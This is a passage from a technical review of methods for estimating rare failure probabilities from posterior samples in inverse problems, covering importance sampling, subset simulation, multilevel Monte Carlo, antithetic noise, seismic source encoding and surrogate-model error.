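The effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of steps. Patel, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Effective Data Resolution in Guided Diffusion Posteriors*, reported a walk of 150,000 steps with an effective sample size of about 40. The task was to infer a field of 128 unknowns from 12 sensors that measured it after heat-like diffusion had smoothed it. Comparing the walk with the posterior's exact formula showed that its spread was also two to eight times too narrow.

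The sampler used Langevin dynamics, whose step size must be small enough for the directions that the sensors constrain most tightly. Steps that small hardly move the sampler along the poorly measured directions, where most of the uncertainty lies. Preconditioning fixed this by rescaling the directions so that one step size suits all of them. The largest stable step rose from about 0.0001 to 2, and the effective sample size rose to 13,753. The samples then matched the exact posterior to within 0.3% in the mean and 0.6% in the standard deviation.

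For a failure probability of 1%, 13,753 independent samples give a relative error of 8.5%, while 40 would contain no failures about two-thirds of the time. An effective sample size computed from an MCMC chain can be too high, because regions the chain never reached don't affect its correlations. This also matters for generative samplers, since researchers often evaluate them against MCMC references.

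For weighted samples, such as those of the particle method that Chen and colleagues developed, a similar formula uses the weights $w_n$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

It equals $N$ when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when a single sample holds nearly all the weight.

### Importance sampling

Plain counting spends almost all its simulations on samples that are safe. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $g$, the proposal, that produces failures more often, and corrects for this with weights. If $\pi$ is the original distribution,

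$$p_f \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \mathbf{1}[x_n \text{ fails}]\,\frac{\pi(x_n)}{g(x_n)}, \qquad x_n \sim g.$$

A sample that $g$ makes 50 times more likely counts for one-fiftieth as much, so the average is still right.

If failure occurs when a single standard Gaussian unknown exceeds 2.33, its probability is 1%. Centring the proposal at 2.33 makes half the samples fail and reduces the number needed for a 10% relative error from 9,900 to about 270. With a threshold of 4.26, where the failure probability is one in 100,000, the number needed falls from 10 million to about 480.

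The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to the failures. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) shows that every weight would then equal $p_f$, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because its density contains the unknown $p_f$, but good methods approximate it.

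A bad proposal can be worse than plain counting. In the Gaussian example, if the proposal's standard deviation is less than 0.71 times the original's, the estimator's variance is infinite, because rare samples far out in the tail receive enormous weights.

Missing one kind of failure is more dangerous because the results can look precise. Suppose the unknown also fails below −2.33, so the true risk is 2%. The proposal centred on 2.33 reaches the lower region less than twice in a million draws, so almost every run would give an estimate near 1% with a small apparent error. A sample that did land there would have a weight of at least 3,000 and would ruin the estimate. In theory the method is still unbiased here, but Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) point out in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* that a proposal with no probability in part of the failure region leaves a bias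 that more samples cannot remove.

Renganathan and Booth guard against this by drawing a slowly shrinking share of the samples from the original distribution. They tested the method on a function of two unknowns with four separate failure regions. The five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 simulations. For two failure thresholds, with true probabilities of 0.2% and 0.009%, the estimates settled near the true values after about 100 and 200 simulations. Plain counting would need about 50,000 and 1.1 million simulations for a relative error of 10%. However, covering every region is much easier with two unknowns than with thousands.

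Wang and colleagues' method handles more unknowns but assumes that most failures lie near a single most likely failure point. It finds that point, approximates the nearby boundary of the failure region with a quadratic surface, and samples on both sides of the surface in case the approximation is inaccurate. They prove that the error stays bounded as the event becomes rarer and grows only moderately with the number of unknowns. The guarantee would not cover a site that can fail in two quite different ways.

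### Failure probabilities after an inversion

In an inverse problem, the original distribution is the posterior, whose density includes the intractable denominator in Bayes' rule. The ratio estimator avoids it by estimating two averages over the prior:

$$p_f = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}\big[\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\;p(y\mid x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}\big[p(y\mid x)\big]}.$$

Importance sampling estimates the numerator and denominator of the ratio separately, each with its own proposal. The best proposal for the denominator is the posterior, and the best for the numerator is the posterior restricted to failures. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is slightly biased. If the two estimates are independent and the estimate of the denominator has a relative error of 5%, the ratio is about 0.25% too high on average.

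Tyagi and colleagues used this estimator for a composite plate with a hole. The unknowns described how the fibres and the surrounding material varied across the plate, and the data were 20 strain readings. The plate counted as failed if its peak stress exceeded a limit. To build the proposals, they approximated the two target distributions by products of small matrices, with one matrix for each unknown, and approached each target through a series of easier distributions.

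With 12 unknowns, rejection sampling was feasible as a check on the new method. It drew 960 million fields from the prior, accepted 167,000 and gave a failure probability of 0.606%. The new method gave 0.588% with 311,000 runs of the structural model, about 3,000 times fewer than rejection sampling needed. The relative difference of 3% is no larger than the sampling error of the rejection estimate, which is based on about 1,000 failures.

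The number of runs grew to 27.6 million for 150 unknowns, a case with no reference value to compare the estimate with. The estimated failure probability fell from 0.6% with 12 unknowns to 0.015% with 30, then rose to 6% with 150. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that the extra unknowns add fine detail that can raise or lower the peak stress.

With 150 unknowns, failure was not rare. The estimates varied by about 12% across three runs, and counting failures among 1,100 independent posterior samples would be as precise. Most of the computation went into reaching the posterior. A correct generative sampler could therefore help most when the data are hard to fit but failures are fairly common, because it supplies the posterior samples and one only has to count the failures.

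### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It works as follows:

1. Draw a few thousand samples and compute the quantity of interest for each.
2. Set an intermediate threshold that the highest 10% exceed.
3. Start MCMC walks from those samples, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold, until there are a few thousand samples above it.
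4. Repeat from step 2 with the new samples until the threshold reaches the safety limit.

The failure probability is the product of the shares at each level. A risk of one in 100,000 takes five levels of 10% each, or about 15,000 simulations at 3,000 samples per level.

In *Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis*, Tyagi and Fuhg (2025) compared it with the matrix-product method on a test with 100 Gaussian unknowns and no measurements, where the exact answer is known. Scatter is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their average.

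| True failure probability | Subset simulation | Matrix-product method | Runs for plain counting to match subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 15,000 runs, 5% scatter | 81,000 runs, 2% scatter | 67,000 |
| 3 in a million | 27,000 runs, 29% scatter | 81,000 runs, 0.2% scatter | 3.5 million |
| 3 in 100 trillion | 54,000 runs, 45% scatter | 82,000 runs, 2% scatter | 150 trillion |

Subset simulation hardly slows down as failures become rarer, but its estimates scatter more. At a failure probability of 0.6%, it is only four or five times more efficient than plain counting, so it is of limited use for the 1% limits common in this field. The test also suits the matrix-product method, because failure in the test depends only on the sum of the unknowns.

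On a steel plate with strain readings and 250 unknowns, the order reversed. Estimates from subset simulation scattered by 18% with 675,000 runs, while those from the matrix-product method scattered by 30% with 1.9 million. Both percentages are rough because they come from three repetitions. The version of subset simulation used here also treats fitting the data as a rare event. It moves in several steps toward fields that rejection sampling would accept, instead of drawing from the prior until such fields appear.

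Subset simulation has two weaknesses. First, the walks have to move freely at every level, and the samples they produce are correlated. Tyagi and colleagues note that getting the walks to move freely takes careful tuning when there are many unknowns. Second, the intermediate thresholds can lead the search to one kind of failure and away from another. If most fields with moderately high pressure lead to one kind, the walks may drop a second kind that appears only at the last level.

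A generative sampler could be combined with either method by searching over its random noise instead of over fields. Once the measurements and the network are fixed, a flow model turns each noise vector $z$ into one field, and $z$ has a known Gaussian distribution. Failure is then an event in Gaussian noise, the setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, and the weights need only Gaussian densities. For subset simulation, each step would replace $z$ with

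$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh noise and $\beta$ sets the step size, generate the new field, and keep it if its simulated pressure is above the current threshold. This move leaves the Gaussian distribution of the noise unchanged, so the walk samples the model's own distribution above the threshold. With 12,800 noise values and a full simulation at each step, the walk could still be slow.

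### Tails that the training data do not contain

Both methods would estimate how often the trained model produces failures, but whether that frequency matches the true failure probability depends on the training examples. In the structural studies, engineers specify the prior by a formula, such as a lognormal field with a given correlation length, so its tail is an explicit assumption that others can dispute. A learned prior has no such formula, and its output far from the training examples depends on how the network extrapolates.

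Suppose a geological simulator produces a dangerous channel once in 10,000 fields. A training set of 5,000 fields, the number used for PIS, would contain no such channel 61% of the time, and would usually contain just one otherwise. The network would have almost no information about how often the channel occurs or what it looks like. Drawing a million samples from the network would give a precise estimate of how often it generates the channel, but that rate could be zero or ten times the simulator's rate.

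The form of the network also affects the tails of its output distribution. Flow models usually start from Gaussian noise, and a smooth network can stretch that noise only by a limited factor, so extreme outputs become rare about as quickly as extreme values of a Gaussian. If real peak pressures have a heavier tail, the model will underestimate the largest ones, even when it fits most of the data well.

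Rare-event methods make these errors, and errors in the surrogate that replaces the simulator, more important because they push the calculation towards unusual fields. Tyagi and colleagues note this risk and use a surrogate whose predicted stiffness always stays between two theoretical bounds. The bounds rule out impossible values but not inaccurate ones, and all their failure probabilities rely on the surrogate.

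Engineers can oversample rare features in the training set and correct for it afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the training data. Suppose one training field in ten contains a channel, but the assumed natural frequency is one in 10,000. The odds of a channel in the posterior samples are then about 1,100 times too high. If 20% of the samples contain a channel, the odds are 0.25, and dividing by 1,100 gives a corrected probability of about 0.02%. If half of the fields with channels fail, channels add about 0.01 percentage points to the failure probability.

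A few hundred samples would be enough to estimate the 20% and the half. But the final figure is proportional to the assumed frequency of one in 10,000, which has to come from geological evidence. If the real frequency were one in 1,000, the contribution to the risk would be ten times larger, and drawing more samples from the model would not reveal the error.

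## Dividing computing time between more samples and more accurate ones

Limited computing time can go toward more samples, which reduce sampling error, or toward more steps per sample, which can reduce sampler bias. Sampler bias is the gap between the correct failure probability and the one that an unlimited ensemble would give. Every estimate contains both errors, so engineers need a way to weigh one against the other.

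### A tighter interval around the wrong answer

Let $p$ be the correct failure probability and $p_s$ the sampler's own, meaning the share of failures in an unlimited ensemble. With $N$ independent samples, the estimate $\hat p$ has a mean squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] = (p_s - p)^2 + \frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{N}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the sampling variance. Only the second shrinks as $N$ grows.

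Suppose the correct risk is 2% but the sampler's distribution gives 0.5%, as a Gaussian would if its spread were about 20% too narrow. The table gives the exact 95% interval when the ensemble contains the expected number of failures. The total error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Samples | Failures | 95% interval | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.01% to 2.8% | 1.58 points |
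| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16% to 1.2% | 1.52 points |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.37% to 0.66% | 1.50 points |

The interval from 200 samples contains the true risk, but the two narrower intervals do not. Drawing more samples cannot bring the total error below 1.5 percentage points, a level that a correct sampler would reach with only 87 samples.

### The best split in a simple case

Suppose that the bias is $b/T$ when each sample takes $T$ steps, and that each step takes one network evaluation. A budget of $C$ evaluations then pays for $N = C/T$ samples. Writing $v$ for $p(1-p)$ and treating it as constant, the mean squared error is

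$$\frac{b^2}{T^2} + \frac{vT}{C}.$$

More steps reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives $2b^2/T^3 = v/C$, so the best choice is

$$T = \left(\frac{2b^2C}{v}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad N = \left(\frac{v}{2b^2}\right)^{1/3} C^{2/3}.$$

The number of steps should grow as the cube root of the budget, and the number of samples as the two-thirds power of the budget. At this optimum the sampling variance is twice the squared bias, and the total error is $\sqrt3\,(bv/2C)^{1/3}$. The next table uses a true risk of 2% and a bias of 0.5 percentage points at 50 steps, which gives $b = 0.25$.

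| Network evaluations | Steps | Samples | Bias | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 250 | 0.63 points | 0.89 points | 1.08 points |
| 80,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 0.31 points | 0.44 points | 0.54 points |
| 640,000 | 160 | 4,000 | 0.16 points | 0.22 points | 0.27 points |

Halving the total error takes eight times the budget, whereas halving the sampling error alone would take four times. With 640,000 evaluations, an engineer would have a total error of 0.63 points if they kept 40 steps and drew 16,000 samples, and 0.89 if they kept 250 samples and used the added evaluations for more steps. The split does not have to be exact, since using twice the best number of steps raises the total error by 19%, and using half raises it by 29%.

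### Where real samplers depart from this

The Gaussian flow from the first section behaves much like the simple case. If the limit is placed so that the correct risk is 2%, its solver gives 0.94% with ten steps, 1.75% with 50 and 1.87% with 100. The bias halves between 50 and 100 steps. When bias falls as $1/T$, doubling the steps halves it, so the remaining bias can be estimated from the change in the result, which is the same size. Adding the change of 0.12 points to 1.87% gives 1.99%. The ensembles have to be large enough, or share enough of their random noise, for the change to be distinguishable from sampling error.

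Other samplers improve at different rates. *Bayesian computation with generative diffusion models by Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Haji-Ali, Pereyra and colleagues, 2025) found that the bias fell roughly as $T^{-0.7}$ on two imaging problems and $T^{-0.8}$ on a third. If the bias falls as $T^{-\alpha}$ and computing time is divided optimally, halving the total error takes $2^{2+1/\alpha}$ times as much computing time. This factor is 8 for $\alpha = 1$, about 11 for $\alpha = 0.7$, and only about 5 for a fourth-order solver, for which $\alpha$ is ideally 4.

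A larger departure is that some bias does not depend on the number of steps. *Polynomial Speedup in Diffusion Models with the Multilevel Euler-Maruyama Method* (Jacot, 2026) separates the error caused by finite steps from the network's own error, which only a better network can reduce. If the network added a fixed 0.5 points of bias in the same direction as the bias from finite steps, the total error in the last row of the table would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.27. The shortcut in diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) has a similar effect. In the earlier example, it made the spread 29% too narrow even with infinitely small steps. More steps can also make the results worse, as they did for the knee-scan sampler that Remy and colleagues had calibrated at 20 steps.

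### Many coarse samples and a few fine corrections

Multilevel Monte Carlo avoids choosing a single number of steps. It estimates an average from many coarse samples, then uses a small number of finer ones to correct the error. Haji-Ali and co-workers first released their version for diffusion models in 2024. It estimates the posterior average of a quantity $f$ as follows:

1. Choose a series of levels. Level 0 uses few steps, such as 8 or 32, and each later level doubles the number.
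2. Draw many samples at level 0 and average $f$ over them.
3. At each higher level, generate pairs of samples, one with that level's number of steps and one with half as many.
4. Average the difference in $f$ between the two members of each pair.
5. Add these average differences to the average from level 0.

If $X_\ell$ is a sample from level $\ell$ and $L$ is the finest level, the method relies on the identity

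$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_L)] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_0)] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_\ell) - f(X_{\ell-1})\big].$$

The intermediate averages cancel, so the result has only the bias of the finest level.

Coupling saves computing time by making the two samples in each pair as alike as possible. Both start from the same noise. For every two steps the fine sample takes, the coarse one takes one, using a weighted sum of the noise from the two fine steps, with weights that give it the right variance. The resulting fields are usually similar, so their differences vary little and a few pairs are enough.

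Let $V_\ell$ be the variance of the difference at level $\ell$ and $C_\ell$ the computation for one pair. The best number of pairs at that level is proportional to $\sqrt{V_\ell/C_\ell}$. For example, suppose a quantity has variance 1, coarse samples take 50 steps, fine samples take 1,000 steps, and the differences have variance 0.01. Then 1,458 coarse samples and 32 pairs give the same precision as 1,000 fine samples, with 106,500 network evaluations instead of a million.

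Haji-Ali and colleagues tested the method on three problems and measured the computation needed for a precision of about 0.1% of the range of pixel values. The method used about 4 times less computation than ordinary sampling for enlarging a 16 × 16 image to 128 × 128, 7 times less for removing heavy noise from small photographs, and 9 times less for filling in the missing centre of a photograph. Their abstract gives the reduction as 4- to 8-fold. The coupling was tightest in the last problem, where the sampler's only randomness was its starting noise. The enlarging sampler needed at least 32 steps at its coarsest level, because fewer steps left so much noise that the paired samples were nearly unrelated.

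All three tests estimated the average squared value of each pixel, which is useful for mapping the spread. The method treats the network run with many steps as the truth, so it removes the error from using fewer steps but not the error in the network itself.

### Why failure counts couple less well

A sample counts as 0 below the failure limit and 1 above it, so a tiny difference between paired samples can change the result from 0 to 1. In the peak-pressure example, the mean is 27 MPa, the standard deviation 1.3 MPa and the limit 30 MPa. If the coarse and fine members of a pair typically differ by 0.13 MPa, then when estimating the average pressure, the variance of the difference is 1% of the variance of the pressure, as in the calculation above.

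For the failure count, a pair contributes to the correction only if one member fails and the other does not, which happens in about 0.2% of pairs. But each of these pairs contributes +1 or −1, so the variance of the difference is about 21% of the variance of the count, and the saving in computing time drops from ninefold to twofold. Matching the precision of 1,000 fine samples would take about 315 pairs, and about half the time none of those pairs would differ in outcome. The correction would then be estimated as zero, with no sign that it was uncertain.

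Better coupling also helps less for a failure count than for an average. Halving the difference within pairs cuts the variance to a quarter for an average but only to a half for a failure count. *MLMC techniques for discontinuous functions* (Giles, 2023) reviews this problem and several remedies. *Adaptive Multilevel Monte Carlo for Probabilities* (2021) develops one of them, adaptive sampling, which uses extra computation on the samples where it is unclear whether a quantity crosses a threshold.

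In the pressure example, only about 2% of coarse samples are within 0.4 MPa of the limit. Repeating only those samples from the same noise, using 1,000 steps each, would bring the average to about 68 evaluations per sample. This works only if coarse errors rarely exceed 0.4 MPa. A coarse sample that missed a permeable channel could have a much larger error, and its pressure would not show that it needed repeating.

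Engineers were combining ordinary physical simulations of different accuracy to estimate failure probabilities before the approach was applied to diffusion samplers. *A multilevel Monte Carlo method for computing failure probabilities* (Elfverson, Hellman and Målqvist, 2014) showed that, for a wide class of problems, as the required accuracy increases, the total computation eventually grows only in proportion to that of a single accurate simulation, even though the number of samples also rises. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) continues this line of work. Haji-Ali and co-workers did not test a failure count, so the saving for a diffusion sampler remains to be measured.

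### Later uses of levels in diffusion models

Gleich and Schmidler (2026), in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, use levels to reduce the guidance bias. At selected steps, their sampler estimates the likelihood of the data for a partly denoised image by completing the denoising several times, mostly in coarse steps. It then copies the promising images and drops the others. The weights use an average over possible clean images instead of the DPS shortcut.

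Doubling the number of steps cut the variance of the differences by a factor of about 1.5 on one task and 2.3 on another, so a saving in computing time on one problem may not carry over to the next. The signed corrections can also add up to a negative likelihood, which the sampler resets to zero, introducing a small bias. A multilevel estimate of a failure probability can be negative for the same reason.

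On six types of image, the new method produced the requested type in 58% of runs, compared with 20% for the baseline, but each run took several times as long. When the baseline used that time for repeated attempts, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the new method. These tests measured only whether an image was of the right type, not whether the ensemble had the right spread.

Jacot builds the levels from networks of different sizes. The sampler calls a small network often and a large one only at randomly chosen steps. If it calls the large network at one step in ten, it multiplies the difference between the two networks' outputs by ten, so the correction is right on average. Unlike ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo, this method produces complete samples, which engineers could run through a simulator and count as usual.

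On 64 × 64 face images, the method was up to four times faster for a diffusion sampler that adds noise at each step. The gain was less clear for a sampler that doesn't add noise at each step. The comparison used the best of 15 random schedules for calling the large networks. It measured how closely each image matched a 1,000-step version, not how accurate the probabilities were.

### Pairing each noise vector with its opposite

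Another way to get more from a fixed number of samples is to choose their starting noise more carefully. For every noise vector $z$, antithetic sampling also uses $-z$, which is equally likely under a Gaussian. If one member of the pair gives a value above the average, the other tends to give one below it, and the two errors partly cancel. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the values from the two members, and $s$ the standard deviation of one value. The average of $N$ samples then has a variance of

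$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{N},$$

so a correlation of −0.5 is worth as much as doubling the number of samples.

In *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Jia, Liu and colleagues found negative correlations in every model they tested. They suggest that the noise-predicting network is nearly antisymmetric, meaning that flipping the sign of its input roughly flips the sign of its output, apart from a constant. For simple statistics such as the brightness of generated images, opposite pairs and related designs gave estimates as accurate as those from 3 to 136 times as many independent samples.

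The gains were much smaller for inverse problems. Jia and colleagues used DPS to reconstruct 200 photographs of faces, with 50 reconstructions for each, and estimated the average reconstruction error. Paired samples gave estimates as precise as 1.34 to 1.84 times as many independent samples would. Another sampler gave gains of about 1.4 on medical images. Jia and colleagues describe the reduction in computing as 34% to 84%, but gains of 1.34 and 1.84 reduce the number of samples needed by 25% and 46%. They also report small gains for strongly nonlinear measures of image quality.

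A rare failure is strongly nonlinear too, and a short calculation shows how little pairing can help. The best possible case is that the two members never fail together. The correlation between their failure counts is then

$$\rho = -\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a risk of 1%, the correlation between the failure indicators in a pair can be no lower than −0.0101, so pairing reduces the number of samples needed by at most about 1%. For a risk of 20%, it could reduce the number by a factor of up to 1.33. If the field responds linearly to the noise, pairing also makes estimates of the spread worse, because both members of a pair lie equally far from the mean and the second adds no information about the spread. Pairing therefore suits estimates of posterior means much better than failure counts. An engineer who uses pairs should compute the error from the pair averages, since the binomial intervals of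 the previous section assume independent samples.

### Firing many seismic sources at once

For some guided samplers, the number of network evaluations hardly affects the total computing time, because the forward model takes most of that time. One example is full-waveform inversion, which infers the speed of sound in rock by matching complete seismic recordings. Each correction requires solving the wave equation twice for every source, once to simulate the waves and once to propagate the mismatch backwards in time to find the gradient.

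In December 2025, Taufik and Alkhalifah reduced this work by combining sources. Their sampler adds up the recordings from a random group of sources, each multiplied by a random weight $w_i$, and simulates the whole group firing at once. Let $r_i$ be the mismatch for source $i$. If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_i w_i r_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2,$$

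because the cross terms between sources average to zero. The combined mismatch is therefore right on average. In any single simulation the cross terms remain and appear as false structure in the rock, which the sampler limits by drawing new groups at every iteration and relying on its learned prior.

Two of the simulated surveys had 128 sources and one had 256. The sampler combined them into four groups and made 300 corrections per sample. The number of wave-equation solutions follows from the formula in the paper:

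| | Per sample | For 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups | 2,400 | 48,000 |
| 128 separate sources | 76,800 | 1.5 million |
| 256 separate sources | 153,600 | 3.1 million |

The reduction is 32-fold or 64-fold. Twenty samples are still too few to estimate a small failure probability, because even if none of them failed, a risk as high as 14% would remain plausible. But 299 samples with combined sources would take about 720,000 solutions, less than half of what 20 samples would take with 128 separate sources.

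This gain is useful for risk estimates only if the spread of the samples is right. Taufik and Alkhalifah use "calibration" to mean that the spread is large where few waves reach the rock, and they report no coverage test. Their method calls for random noise in each correction, but their experiments used Adam, an ordinary optimisation algorithm, without the noise. They warn that leaving it out can make the variance too small. The simulated tests also started from a smoothed copy of the true rock, which an operator would not have.

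The sampler's wave-speed errors were 54% lower than its competitor's on one survey, 23% lower on another and 5% lower on the third. The competitor had no learned prior, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining sources.

### The simulation that follows each sample

Every sample also has to go through a simulation of the planned action. If this takes as long as $s$ network evaluations, the budget pays for $N = C/(T+s)$ samples and the mean squared error becomes

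$$\frac{b^2}{T^2} + \frac{v(T+s)}{C}.$$

The derivative with respect to $T$ is the same as before, so the formula for the best number of steps does not change, although $C$ must now also cover the simulations.

When each sample is then run through a full simulator, using fewer sampling steps gains very little. Suppose one simulation takes as long as 10,000 network evaluations and the total budget is 10 million evaluations. With the earlier values of $b$ and $v$, the best choice is 400 steps and about 960 samples. Cutting the steps to 50 would allow only about 35 more samples and raise the bias from 0.06 to 0.5 percentage points.

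A surrogate changes this balance by reducing the computing time per sample. At the faulted carbon storage site that Han and Durlofsky modelled, one full flow simulation took about 13 minutes on 32 processor cores, while the surrogate took about 0.06 seconds per quantity on one graphics processor. Running 1,000 samples one after another would take about nine days with the simulator and about a minute per quantity with the surrogate.

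However, the surrogate's 4,000 training simulations would take 36 days on the same 32 cores. For a single plan and 1,000 samples, running the simulator directly would be quicker. The surrogate is worthwhile when an operator compares many plans or also uses it for inference. Han and Durlofsky's MCMC runs called the surrogate between 1.4 million and 3.2 million times.

A surrogate also adds an error that more samples cannot remove. The next table shows how different errors would affect the peak-pressure example.

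| Surrogate error | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 0.5 MPa too low in every sample | 0.4% |
| Pulls each result 10% of the way towards the mean | 0.5% |
| Random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 MPa | 1.6% |

The third row is a particular concern because networks trained to minimise average error tend to predict rare extremes as too close to the average. A low median error is weak evidence that a failure count is accurate, since the count depends on accuracy near the limit.

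Han and Durlofsky allowed for surrogate error when fitting the monitoring data, by adding its covariance to that of the measurement noise, but they did not include surrogate error in the predictions. For one of three injection strategies, the true extent of the gas around a well was somewhat above the 95th percentile of the predictions. They suggest that their treatment of model error may be the reason.

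Engineers can correct the surrogate in the same way as a coarse sample. They run it on all $N$ samples, run the full simulator on a random subset of $M$, and add the average difference:

$$p_f \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tilde Q_n > c] + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\mathbf{1}[Q_m > c] - \mathbf{1}[\tilde Q_m > c]\Big),$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the surrogate's result and $Q$ is the simulator's. The correction again depends on a few samples where the two disagree about failure. It is more efficient to simulate mainly the samples near the limit, along with some from elsewhere, and weight them as in importance sampling. With 10,000 samples, about 180 would lie within 0.4 MPa of the limit. At 13 minutes each, simulating them would take 39 hours, compared with 90 days for all 10,000.

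This corrects the predictions but not the samples. If a surrogate also guided the sampler, the samples follow the surrogate's posterior, which may differ from the full simulator's. *Accelerating Bayesian Inference via Multi-Fidelity Transport Map Coupling* (2025) addresses this by sampling from each model's posterior and using transport maps, which carry one distribution into another, to keep the samples correlated across models. The computing time saved depends on that correlation. If the two models' results have equal variance, their difference has 1% of that variance at a correlation of 0.995 and 20% at 0.9.
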